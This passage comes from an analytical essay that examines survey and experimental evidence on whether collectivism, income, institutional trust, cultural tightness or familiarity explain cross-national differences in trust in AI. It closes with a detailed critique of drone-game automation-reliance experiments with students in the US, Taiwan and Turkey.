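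Another explanation is based on what people expect of each job. Dong, Conway and colleagues found that people fear AI in an occupation when they think AI lacks the psychological traits the work requires. Beliefs about what each occupation requires and what AI can offer also predicted differences between countries. People in two countries might therefore disagree about an AI doctor because they expect different things of doctors, even if they have the same model of the self.

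The survey method could also have widened the gaps between countries. Agreeing with any of the four statements meant willingness, and some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. If this habit is more common in some countries, it would raise their figures for every role. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a single underlying factor fitted the four answers well, which could reflect a general readiness to delegate, a habit of agreeing, or both. The habit can't fully explain the answers, since respondents were far readier to accept a companion than a doctor. Online surveys also overrepresent urban, educated and digitally skilled people. This probably distorts the results most in countries where fewer people are online, several of which were among the most willing.

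### The order of the regions

The regional results come from a second paper on the same survey, by Liebherr, Yankouskaya and four colleagues. They used all 35,018 respondents and grouped the 35 countries into nine cultural clusters. Dolan (2026) describes the paper for the news site PsyPost in *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion*.

Respondents in the Arab-Islamic, Confucian-Asian, Sub-Saharan African and South Asian clusters were more willing to delegate social roles to AI than those in the Anglo cluster, which includes the United States and the United Kingdom. Those in the Nordic and Germanic European clusters were the least willing. In the Sub-Saharan African cluster, 62.5% were willing to delegate the role of companion, compared with 32.9% in the Nordic cluster. For the role of teacher, the share was 38.1% in the Arab-Islamic cluster and 17.5% in the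 Nordic cluster.

These percentages do not match the country figures in the first paper, where no country fell below 50.8% for the companion or 24.9% for the teacher. A regional average can't be lower than the lowest country in the region. The two papers must have scored, weighted or selected the answers differently, so their percentages shouldn't be combined.

These results are also hard to generalize to whole regions. Sweden was the survey's only Nordic country and Germany its only German-speaking one. Unless the researchers grouped a neighbour such as Estonia with them, the two least willing regions each consist of one country with about a thousand respondents. The larger regions combine countries with different results. China and South Korea would both normally count as Confucian-Asian, but in the first paper China was near the top and South Korea in the middle.

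Nordic and Germanic respondents were the least willing to hand social roles to AI, followed by Anglo respondents. If individualism made people reluctant to delegate, the Anglo cluster should have ranked last, because the United States scored 91 and the United Kingdom 89 on Hofstede's original individualism scale, while Sweden scored 71 and Germany 67. Individualism could still explain why all three clusters were less willing than the Asian, African and Arab ones, but something else must have put the Nordic and Germanic respondents below the Anglo ones.

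The researchers told Dolan that they could not formally establish measurement equivalence, meaning that the same answer reflects the same attitude in every culture. They described the cultural differences as "promising patterns rather than definitive evidence of cultural mechanisms". They also noted that people who say they would let an AI make a diagnosis may not do so when facing a real medical decision.

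### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

The second paper was mainly about self-determination theory, which explains motivation and holds that people do well when they satisfy three psychological needs. These are autonomy (acting and deciding by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable and effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues (2023) had already applied the theory to attitudes towards AI. According to Dolan, they found that people in several European countries who satisfied these needs through technology viewed AI more positively.

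Liebherr and colleagues used single-sentence questions to measure how far respondents felt their needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness were satisfied. Competence predicted willingness to delegate to AI most consistently, especially for the roles of doctor and teacher. Autonomy was associated with accepting an AI as a mental-health advisor or companion. Relatedness had the weakest effect and did not reliably predict willingness worldwide.

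This counts against a simple version of the idea that communal ties drive acceptance, as do the weak correlations that Zhang and colleagues found between trust in acquaintances and trust in AI. So does the first paper's result for loneliness, which is nearly the opposite of relatedness. Very lonely and hardly lonely respondents differed by only 0.2 percentage points in their probability of accepting an AI companion. The two papers share their respondents, though, so the loneliness result is not independent confirmation.

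Still, feeling connected differs from being collectivist. A Swede with close friends may score high on relatedness, while someone in a collectivist society who has fallen out with their family may score low. Connection could also have two opposite effects that cancel out, since well-connected people might extend their trust to AI but have less use for its company. To test the communal explanation properly, researchers would have to ask people how much they value their group and the duties it brings, as well as how connected they feel.

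Relatedness did matter more in some cultural contexts, particularly for what the researchers called socially embedded roles. If these contexts were the collectivist ones, the result would support the claim, but the researchers didn't tell Dolan which contexts these were. Nine clusters and four roles give 36 combinations to test for an effect of relatedness, and one or two would be expected to reach the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

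The autonomy results are also hard to reconcile with the claim. People who feel in control of their decisions were more willing to accept an AI in the two emotional roles, though they might be expected to guard that control if AI threatens autonomy. Perhaps people who feel secure in their autonomy see less of a threat. The link between autonomy and accepting AI for expert tasks was much stronger in South Asia and parts of Europe than elsewhere, which is a strange combination if autonomy mainly concerns individualists.

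### Trust among people who already use the technology

Relatedness was a much better predictor in another survey. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 11,259 adults surveyed in autumn 2024. On a scale of 1 to 7, respondents rated their trust in AI in general, the companies developing it, and large social media companies such as Meta and X. Relatedness predicted all three kinds of trust in all twelve countries.

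Relatedness predicted trust in AI, with standardised coefficients ranging from 0.19 in Italy to 0.40 in Poland. A coefficient of 0.30 means that a person one standard deviation higher on relatedness trusts AI 0.30 standard deviations more, other things being equal. Autonomy was associated with more trust in AI in Ireland, Finland and Poland, but less in South Africa. Competence barely predicted trust in AI in South Africa and did not predict it in the other countries.

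The surveys seem to disagree about relatedness, but they measured different things.

| | 35-country survey (2023) | 12-country survey (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Feeling connected to other people | Feeling that new technologies help one connect with people who matter |
| Outcome | Willingness to give AI a role | Trust in AI and technology companies |
| Respondents | Internet users | Daily users of smart or AI technology |
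| Result for relatedness | Not a reliable predictor worldwide | A predictor in every country |

In the 12-country survey, a person who is close to their family but does not like gadgets would score low on relatedness. A high score already implies a favourable view of technology, so a link with trust in AI is to be expected. Cvetkovic and colleagues controlled for positive attitudes to AI, but with only four questions, none about technology in general. They suggest that using AI is a "group phenomenon", in which people feel supported because they belong with other users. A simpler explanation is that people trust technology that has kept them in touch with their friends. This would also explain why relatedness was the most consistent predictor of trust in social media companies, since their services keep people in touch.

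The wording may also have strengthened the link between relatedness and trust. The sample statement for relatedness is positive, while those for autonomy and competence are complaints, such as that new technologies make people do things they don't want to do. Someone who agrees with every statement would therefore appear to have high relatedness and trust but low autonomy and competence.

The study also defined "user" broadly. People qualified if they used at least one technology from a list every day, and the list included smart watches and robot vacuum cleaners as well as ChatGPT. This excluded people who avoid all such devices, among whom any resistance to AI should be strongest.

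The national averages in this survey seem at first to support the communal explanation. Trust in AI was highest in Brazil (4.55) and South Africa (4.45), followed by Japan (3.81) and Portugal (3.79), and lowest in Ireland (3.01). Across the twelve countries, average relatedness and average trust correlate at about 0.91, much more strongly than the individual results would suggest.

But the project recruited respondents through two companies, Norstat in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, and Dynata in the other six countries. Reported trust in AI was higher in every Dynata country than in any Norstat country. The Dynata samples were also younger, with average ages from 37 to 47, compared with 49 to 52 for Norstat. Some of the apparent national differences may therefore come from who joins each company's panel.

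Comparisons among people in the same country avoid this problem, because everyone there came from the same panel. The link between relatedness and trust was slightly weaker in Portugal, Brazil and Japan, which have the lowest scores of the twelve countries on Hofstede's original individualism scale. Their coefficients were 0.22, 0.26 and 0.27, compared with an average of 0.30 for the other nine. If communal culture made relatedness matter, the link should be stronger in the less individualist countries.

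## International opinion surveys and explanations other than collectivism

Polling organisations survey people about AI in dozens of countries, including both rich and poor countries with low individualism scores. Their surveys can be used to check whether collectivism is still associated with warmer views of AI among countries with similar incomes. They also suggest several explanations that do not involve collectivism.

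### Worry, optimism and trust in the largest surveys

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) presents the results and reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. In the median country, 37% of people were more worried than excited about AI and 41% were equally worried and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In Australia, South Korea and the United States, roughly 70% or more of adults expected AI to eliminate jobs over the next two decades. The US figure was 71%, the third highest in the survey, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026).

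Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It also asks about AI and jobs. Neither question measures whether people believe what an AI tells them. The jobs question is even further from measuring trust, since someone may expect AI to replace workers because they think it does good work.

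Gallup, an American polling company, also surveyed 37 countries, and its headline was much more positive. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, though trust varies widely and people in Western countries are very worried. In 34 of the 37, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). According to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a finding Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West."

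Pew and Gallup could both be right, because many people are both excited and nervous about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found the two feelings nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. A question that makes these people choose one feeling can produce a different ranking of countries from a question that records both. A country's place in any single poll is therefore weak evidence about its culture.

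The survey most relevant to trust is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,001 in each, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers compared advanced and emerging economies, using the International Monetary Fund's classification.

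| Share of respondents who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| Accept their use | 84% | 65% |
| Use AI regularly | 80% | 58% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 74% | 51% |
| Report knowledge of AI | 64% | 46% |
| Have had training or education in AI | 50% | 32% |

These differences remained when Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education. But the "emerging" countries are not all poor or collectivist. They include Poland and Hungary, as well as the United Arab Emirates, where average income is higher than in Portugal or Greece, which both count as advanced.

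People in emerging economies trust AI more, but they do not necessarily check its answers less. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI both trusted it more and engaged with it more critically, and people in emerging economies reported knowing more. Among employees worldwide, two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These self-reports are more direct evidence of overreliance than trust ratings are, but they may undercount mistakes, because people who never check an answer may miss its errors.

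### Collectivism and income in the same comparison

Pew's previous survey, from spring 2025, covered 25 countries. The table lists some of its results alongside scores on Hofstede's original individualism scale. The shares for the United States, Italy, India and South Korea come from Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* and Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The approximate shares come from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*.

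| Country | More concerned than excited | Individualism score | Income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 91 | High |
| Italy | 50% | 76 | High |
| Australia | About half | 90 | High |
| Greece | About half | 35 | High |
| Brazil | About half | 38 | Middle |
| India | 19% | 48 | Middle |
| South Korea | 16% | 18 | High |

South Korea and the United States are both rich, but Americans were three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI. This supports collectivism over income as an explanation for why some countries worry more, and so does some evidence on Japan. In the 29-country survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed, people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and with robots performing surgery. Americans were more worried than average about driverless cars, but close to average on surgery.

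Greece fits much less well. It is a rich country with a low individualism score, and its people were about as worried as Americans. Brazil also has a low score and is poorer than the United States, so both collectivism and income predict less worry there, but Brazilians were no less worried than Americans.

Income does not fully explain the differences between rich and poorer collectivist countries either. India and South Korea were almost equally worried about AI. If lower income made people keener on AI, India would be clearly less worried. In the survey by Bautista and colleagues, the Philippines had the highest concern on all three subjects: driverless cars, robotic surgery and job losses. It is much poorer than Japan or South Korea and scores 32 for individualism, lower than Japan's 46. Its position contradicts the idea that poorer or collectivist countries are always more welcoming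 of AI.

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, which measured trust most directly, collectivism does little to explain which rich countries trust AI. They named five advanced economies with comparatively high trust, acceptance and adoption of AI: Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Israel and Latvia. Singapore, which scores 20 for individualism, fits the collectivist explanation, but Norway and Switzerland score 69 and 68, about the same as Germany. Japan and South Korea took part in the survey but were not among the five.

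South Korea's position also varies by question. Few South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, but in 2026 about seven in ten or more expected it to eliminate jobs. Their willingness to hand social roles to AI was in the middle of the range. South Koreans probably have no single attitude to AI that collectivism could explain. They may be comfortable with machines, expect them to take over a lot of work, and still prefer a human teacher.

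### Why country averages can mislead about people

Income also shows the risk of the ecological fallacy, which is to assume that a pattern among countries holds among individuals. People in advanced economies trusted AI less than people in emerging ones, but Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes trusted AI more than people with lower incomes. University graduates also reported more trust than others.

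Both findings can be true at once. Suppose half the people in each group of countries are higher earners for their country and half are lower earners, and these two halves trust AI at the following rates. The averages are real, and the other figures are invented.

| | Higher earners | Lower earners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging economies | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| Advanced economies | 44% | 34% | 39% |

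Higher earners trust AI 10 points more than lower earners in the same group, but the richer group trusts it 18 points less than the poorer group. Anyone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that individuals with higher incomes trust AI less.

Collectivism could be linked to less worry about AI when countries are compared, but to more worry among people within a country. South Koreans on average worry less about AI than Americans and are more collectivist, but the most collectivist South Koreans might still be the most worried, perhaps because they care more about relatives and colleagues who could lose their jobs. The polls' country averages cannot show whether this is true.

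Living in a rich country could lower everyone's trust in AI, for example through critical news coverage or high expectations of public services, even if earning more raises a person's own trust. This could explain the difference between countries, and it would be an effect of the country rather than of people's personal values. In the collectivism explanation, by contrast, people trust AI because of how they see themselves.

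### What people expect to gain

People can welcome AI because they hope to benefit from it. A chatbot that gives fairly good medical information is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor than to someone with a clinic on the next street. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more likely to expect benefits from AI and to say they had already received them. In a statistical model, expected benefits had the second strongest influence on trust.

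Richer countries have more to lose from AI. People there generally worry more than people in middle-income countries that AI will widen economic inequality, according to The News International's report on Pew's 2026 survey. This explanation does not require people to differ in how they see the self. It would predict that an individualist in a poor country is enthusiastic about AI and that a collectivist with a secure office job is nervous about it.

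National income does not fully explain attitudes toward AI, since the Philippines is poor but its people are worried about AI. Trust may also partly lead people to expect benefits, because anyone who thinks AI gives bad answers will not expect much good from it. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so their model cannot show whether trust or expected benefits came first.

Changes over time help separate such explanations from culture, since a country's values do not change much in two years. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to 75% by the 2024 survey, and the share who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. Both changes were larger than the 18-point gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. Presumably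 Brazilians had seen more of what AI does, or heard more about it, by 2024.

### Trust in government and corrupt officials

In Gillespie and colleagues' model, confidence in institutions had the strongest influence on trust in AI. This measure of confidence combined how adequate people thought existing laws and safeguards were with how confident they were that governments, companies and others would use AI in the public interest. People in emerging economies were more likely to consider the existing rules adequate and had more confidence in technology companies.

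In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in any country surveyed, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. Some years earlier, Kapania and colleagues found widespread acceptance of AI decisions among Indians. People who assume that the authorities would not allow a dangerous product may accept AI for the same reason they accept tap water, without seeing it as an extension of themselves.

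Esade pointed out the appeal of fixed rules in corrupt countries, which would lead people to trust AI *because* they distrust the state. In that case, those with the least faith in their institutions should trust AI most. If people instead extend their confidence in the state to AI, those with the most faith in their institutions should trust it most. The results from Gillespie and colleagues favour this second prediction.

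The countries that trust AI also fit the corruption explanation poorly. Singapore, Norway and Switzerland are among the advanced economies with high trust in AI, and they regularly rank among the least corrupt countries. Corruption may still matter for particular decisions. A person applying for a building permit could prefer an algorithm to the local clerk while trusting the national government to regulate AI. Researchers could test this by asking people which kinds of decision they would leave to a machine, then comparing the answers of those in the same country who have and have not had to pay a bribe.

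Answers to survey questions about AI can also depend on what people think of a foreign power. Pew asked people in seven middle-income countries whom they trusted to regulate AI, and a median of 43% trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, connected this with China's growing popularity in many such countries.

### Westernness and democracy

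*WEIRD?* (Howell, 2025) tested whether several national characteristics were related to answers in a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries. The title refers to psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Most participants in psychology experiments come from these societies, and they often differ from people elsewhere.

Howell used regression to relate each country's survey answers to its characteristics. People in countries with more education and higher average incomes were less willing to trust AI, reported understanding it less, and were less likely to expect it to change their lives. "Westernness" and more developed democratic institutions also predicted smaller shares of people with positive views of AI, whether analyzed alone or together with the other factors.

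The result for Westernness fits the claim about collectivism, since most countries with high individualism scores are Western, but it fits equally well with differences in religion, films or the age of the population. Howell did not include a separate measure of collectivism, and characteristics that mostly occur together are very hard to separate with only 31 countries.

Howell suggests that people in WEIRD societies rely on courts, regulators and other institutions to make it safe to deal with strangers, such as when buying from an unfamiliar company, while people in other societies rely more on friends, family and close community. A new technology without clear rules would then seem especially risky to people who expect the state to check such things. Howell also found that European countries differed from other Western ones in their perceptions of data privacy, and argues that the mere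 presence of regulation may reassure people, whether or not it makes them safer.

Community can play a role in Howell's argument, but a different one than in the idea that collectivists see AI as part of their community. The argument requires only that people in some countries do not depend on regulators for reassurance. It could also explain why Gillespie and colleagues found more satisfaction with existing rules in emerging economies, where people may have expected less of those rules.

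Norway and Switzerland are again exceptions, since both are Western, rich, highly educated and democratic, yet have comparatively high trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues found consistently positive attitudes in China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, none of which is a democracy. Some people in such countries may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, even in an anonymous survey. However, attitudes were just as positive in India and Nigeria, which hold competitive elections.

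### Familiarity with AI

Fagan linked the greater fear of job losses in rich countries to awareness of AI. People there were more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI, and those who had were more likely to believe that it would eliminate jobs. On this view, people in poorer countries worry less because fewer of them have heard much about AI.

BOOM reports that only 14% of Indians in the 2025 survey had heard or read a lot about AI, and another 32% had heard a little. India's low level of concern may therefore come partly from people who had no opinion about AI, and their lack of concern is not evidence that they trust it.

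Within countries, people who are more familiar with AI are often less worried about it, even though better-informed countries tend to be more worried. Pew Research Center found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 52% of people who were online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who were online almost constantly. Familiarity could make people like AI, or people who like AI could read more about it. In either case, using the differences between countries to conclude that well-informed people worry most would be another ecological fallacy. A person may also find AI exciting while expecting it to destroy jobs.

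The surveys give conflicting results about which countries know the most about AI. Gillespie and colleagues found more reported knowledge and regular use in emerging economies, and Howell found more reported understanding in countries with less education. But Pew surveyed 25 countries and found that India and Kenya were the only two where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little about AI. Differences in survey method probably explain much of this conflict. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed people online, as did the researchers who studied delegation, and half of Gillespie and colleagues' whole sample had been to university. Controlling for education only partly corrects for this, so some of the 18-point gap in trust may come from comparing the general public in rich countries with the more connected part of the public in poorer ones.

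### Cultural tightness and managers' reliance on AI

All these surveys measure opinions. *Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (Cerar, Minbaeva and Nell, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour. It examined how far 172 managers in seven countries relied on an AI tool's advice in vignettes, short fictional cases in which a manager makes a strategic decision for a company with the tool's help.

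Managers in tighter cultures, those with stricter norms, relied on the AI more, and government endorsement of AI strengthened their reliance. Cerar and colleagues explain that people in such cultures internalise rules and norms set by those above them, so official approval gives them a reason to use the technology.

Tightness could produce this result among people who are not collectivist. Suppose a manager thinks her own plan has a 60% chance of success and the AI's plan has a 50% chance. If the plan she chooses fails, she loses L, in money or reputation. If she overrode the AI and then failed, she also loses s, a penalty for departing from what her company expects. Her expected loss is 0.5L if she follows the AI and 0.4(L + s) if she overrides it, so she does better to follow the AI whenever s is greater than a quarter of L.

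If she expects colleagues to blame her much more for an unusual mistake than for an approved one, she will follow advice she believes is worse than her own judgment, even if she doesn't trust the AI, feel close to it or care about her group. Government endorsement would strengthen the effect by making it clearer which choice is approved.

AI can also acquire authority in practice this way, even if nobody believes that it is usually right. Power distance may contribute, because people in authority set these norms. Comparing a flat organisation that has strict rules with a hierarchical one that has loose rules would help to separate the effects of hierarchy and strict norms. Comparing whole countries mostly does not, because the two often occur together.

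The sample was small for a comparison of cultures. There were about 25 managers per country, and managers in the same country resemble one another, so each additional one provides less new information about the effect of culture. If countries accounted for 5 to 7% of the variation in reliance, as they did for attitudes in the survey by Bautista and colleagues, the 172 answers would provide only as much information as about 65 to 80 independent ones. More importantly, there were only seven countries, and many factors other than tightness could have put them in the same order. Strategic decisions also rarely have a known right answer, so greater reliance on the AI was not necessarily overreliance. The cases were also fictional, so following the AI did not put a manager's bonus or job at risk.

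The opinion surveys offer some rough support for tightness as an explanation. In a 2011 comparison of 33 nations, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues rated South Korea, India, Singapore and Norway as tight, and the United States, Australia, Brazil and Greece as loose. Tightness matches the surveys better than individualism does. It separates Norway, where trust in AI is high, from other individualist countries, and it groups the United States with Brazil and Greece, where people are also worried about AI. Israel does not fit, because it was among the loosest nations but has high trust in AI and little concern about it.

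If tight norms make people rely on AI because an authority has approved it, the same norms should also make them avoid AI where an authority disapproves. Collectivism does not predict this. To test it, a company could tell half of its managers in each country that head office encourages them to follow an AI system's advice, and the other half that it expects them to decide for themselves. The two groups should differ much more in tight countries than in loose ones.

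## Automation experiments in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Before language models were widely used, researchers studied reliance on simpler aids, such as alarms and route planners. Chien, Lewis and colleagues ran an early large experiment on culture and reliance, reported in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (2018). They compared 360 university students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, who played a drone game with a simulated tool that marked suspected targets in images. Students could not ask the tool for explanations or converse with it, so the results apply only indirectly to chatbots.

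### Finding targets with an imperfect aid

Each student supervised five simulated drones. They had to steer the drones away from each other and from hazard areas and, whenever a drone reached its destination, decide whether to attack. The screen then showed a low-resolution image that might contain an assigned target. Students chose "Hit" to attack or "Safe" to call off the attack. They could first press "Check", which produced a sharper image after three seconds.

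The aid, called the target finder, gave each image a coloured border. Red meant a target was likely, yellow meant the aid was less certain, and green meant a target was unlikely. On red and yellow images, the aid also drew a box around the suspected target. Students followed the aid if they chose Hit on red or yellow and Safe on green. The game showed students after every decision whether they had been right.

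Chien and colleagues gave half the students a less reliable aid. Red and green signals were right 80% of the time for everyone, but yellow signals were right 80% of the time for one group and 20% for the other. They put the aid's overall reliability at 80% for the first group and 60% for the second. Each student played two ten-minute sessions with different workloads. In one session the drones flew twice as fast, so new images arrived more often.

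The researchers counted a decision as overreliance if the student followed the aid and was wrong. Students saw the aid's signal and the image together, so this count may include mistakes they would have made without the aid.

### A trust questionnaire for three countries

Most existing questionnaires on trust in automation had been developed with Western respondents. In *An Empirical Model of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (2014), Chien, Lewis and colleagues began a new questionnaire by pooling 110 statements from eight existing scales. They asked 65 people online to respond, and kept the statements whose answers clustered together.

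*The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, 2016), a doctoral dissertation, describes the later stages of the questionnaire's development. After adding and dropping statements, the team tested 50 on 311 people in the three countries, using Chinese and Turkish translations, then used data from the drone experiment to cut these to 18. Nine measure trust in automation generally, and students answered them about smartphones before the game. The other nine measure trust in a particular aid, and students answered them after each session.

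At first, neither set of nine statements passed a strict test of whether each statement reflects trust equally well in every country. One statement about performance was less closely tied to its part of the scale in Taiwan (a loading of 0.65) than in the United States (0.89) or Turkey (0.79), and a statement about how the aid works was a weak measure in the United States. Each set passed when Chien left out the statement or the country that caused the problem. Chien kept all 18 statements because they met a more lenient criterion that depends less on sample size.

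These tests do not fully justify comparing average scores between countries. That comparison also requires people with equal trust to give the same average answer to each statement, whatever their country, and Chien's tests covered only how strongly the statements and parts of the scale were related to trust. Using smartphones as the example also complicates the comparison. The largest gap between countries was on statements about whether a smartphone provides good and sufficient information, where Americans averaged 4.02 out of 5, Taiwanese students 3.82 and Turkish students 3.07. Turkish students may have trusted automation less, or they may have found less good information in Turkish on their phones.

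### Similar reliance, different mistakes

The table combines general trust before the game with behaviour across both sessions.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust in automation (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Decisions that followed the aid | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| Decisions that followed the aid and were wrong | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Decisions that rejected the aid and were wrong | 6% | 6% | 8% |
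| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Checks per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Americans reported the most general trust and Turkish students the least. After using the target finder, Americans and Taiwanese students trusted it about equally, and Turkish students trusted it less. Yet all three groups followed it equally often, so the differences in trust between groups did not predict how much each group relied on it.

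The overreliance figures in the table are shares of all decisions. Converted to shares of the aid's wrong suggestions, they come to roughly 30% for Americans, 34% for Taiwanese students and 38% for Turkish students. These percentages are approximate because the same figures imply that the aid was right about 60% of the time, while its stated reliability levels average 70%. Turkish students relied on wrong suggestions significantly more than either other group, but the difference between Taiwanese students and Americans was not significant. If collectivism caused overreliance, Taiwanese students should have relied on wrong suggestions the most, since Taiwan has the lowest individualism score of the three on Hofstede's scale.

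Turkish students also rejected more right suggestions, so deference to the aid is a poor explanation for their mistakes. Trouble telling whether a target was present would explain both kinds of error. Their steering results also suggest that they found the work difficult. Among students who had no help with steering, the Turkish group scored 22.05 on a measure of time spent dangerously close to other drones, compared with about 16.3 for Americans and 16.4 for Taiwanese students. The Turkish students may have been less practised at this kind of task, since they used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for Americans and 31 for Taiwanese students.

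How much students checked the automated aid is the closest measure in these experiments of attitudes toward AI authority. Chien and colleagues expected Taiwanese and Turkish students to check more than Americans because they considered both cultures more inclined to monitor people. Taiwanese students checked slightly more than Americans, but the difference was not significant. Turkish students checked the least, although they trusted the aid least. Greater trust therefore does not explain why some groups checked less.

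Across the whole sample, students who trusted the target finder more followed it slightly more often (a correlation of 0.14) but overrelied on it slightly less (−0.14). The negative correlation could arise solely because students with the less reliable aid trusted it less and also received more wrong suggestions, which gave them more chances to overrely. Trust therefore did not necessarily make students more careful.

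### Lower reliability and higher workload

Students in all three countries trusted the more reliable aid more. They also agreed with its red and yellow signals far more often, but much of that increase arose because more of those signals were right, so accuracy is a better measure of whether students deferred too much. With the less reliable aid, American students made correct decisions 80% of the time, Taiwanese students 79% and Turkish students 75%. Following every signal would have given about 60%, so no group deferred blindly.

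With the more reliable aid, the figures rose to 84%, 81% and 78%. Turkish students would then have done slightly better (80%) by following every signal. Taiwanese students unexpectedly checked more when the aid was reliable (0.55 checks per decision) than when it was not (0.47). American and Turkish students checked slightly less.

After the aid's first failure, Taiwanese students followed its next signal 65% of the time, Turkish students 62% and Americans 56%, but these differences were not statistically significant. Turkish students made significantly more overreliance errors at this point, at 45% of decisions, compared with 34% for Taiwanese students and 33% for Americans. Across all decisions after failures, Taiwanese students were correct 76% of the time, compared with 71% for Americans and 67% for Turkish students. So even if Taiwanese students were more willing to follow the aid after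 it failed, they were not worse at judging when to use it.

Overall, students followed red and yellow signals somewhat more and green signals less when the drones were faster. Taiwanese and Turkish students also trusted the aid more in the faster session, while Americans' trust did not change. Accuracy rose from 78% to 82% in Taiwan and from 74% to 78% in Turkey, but fell from 83% to 81% in the United States.

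Chien and colleagues suggest that the groups whose own accuracy was close to or below the aid's benefited from following it more. They also note that faster drones brought more images and therefore more feedback, which could have raised trust. Neither explanation depends on a cultural difference in attitudes to authority.

### Accepting routes without an explanation

The best evidence for greater deference in Taiwan comes from the steering task, which Chien, Lewis and colleagues analysed in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They tested 30 students per country in each of four conditions: no help, a marker showing where drones were at risk, an automatic new route that students could accept with one click, or both.

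| Average number of automatic routes accepted | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route without a marker | 6.62 | 11.25 | 4.32 |
| Route with a marker | 13.40 | 14.67 | 12.95 |

When students could not see why the system recommended a route change, those in Taiwan accepted far more changes than those in the United States and Turkey. A marker showing the reason removed most of the difference, mainly because American and Turkish students became much more willing to accept changes. Chien and colleagues conclude that Taiwanese students accept recommendations they do not understand because they come from an "authoritative source", and call this automation bias.

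The acceptance figures fit part of the claim about AI authority, because Taiwanese students needed less explanation before they acted. But the figures do not show overreliance. The system that detected risks was right 90% of the time, and the routes always avoided the danger, so accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones while adding a few unnecessary detours. Taiwanese students without the marker had the least damage from such collisions, at 12.46, compared with 14.19 for Americans and 21.42 for Turkish students, who both relied on the system too little.

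The experiment also did not test whether authority was the reason, because it did not compare students who were told that an expert or a commander had approved the routes with students who were told that no one had. Taiwanese students might instead have noticed sooner that the routes worked, or cared less about controlling the drones themselves. Their trust in the system did not significantly predict how many routes they accepted (a correlation of 0.17), while it did among American (0.27) and Turkish (0.44) students. But each country had only 30 students, with two sessions each, so these correlations are too imprecise to show that trust mattered less in Taiwan.

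### Whether three countries can separate the cultural dimensions

The researchers drew on individualism, power distance and uncertainty avoidance (how threatened people feel by uncertain or unknown situations). They also used a theory that divides cultures into three types. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, people judge their worth by their own standards and trust others until given a reason not to. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, people's worth depends on others' opinions and their place in a stable hierarchy. In "honor" cultures such as Turkey, people have to defend their reputation and are slow to trust.

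Chien and colleagues attribute Americans' high initial trust to dignity culture, which they describe as highly individualist, and Turkish students' low trust to honor culture. Because of power distance, they expected Taiwanese students to keep following an aid after it failed. They expected Turkish students to be slow to return to the aid after a failure, partly because of high uncertainty avoidance, but the Turkish students were not slow to return.

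Researchers sometimes explained the same result differently. Taiwanese students were willing to follow the aid after its first failure. Chien attributes this to low individualism, which supposedly left them with too little confidence in their own decisions, but the experiment did not measure that confidence.

Chien, Lewis and colleagues also measured the students' own values, and the averages differed sharply from Hofstede's country scores (*Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five Personality Traits*, 2016).

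| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism: Hofstede (0 to 100) | 91 | 17 | 37 |
| Individualism: students (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| Power distance: Hofstede (0 to 100) | 40 | 58 | 66 |
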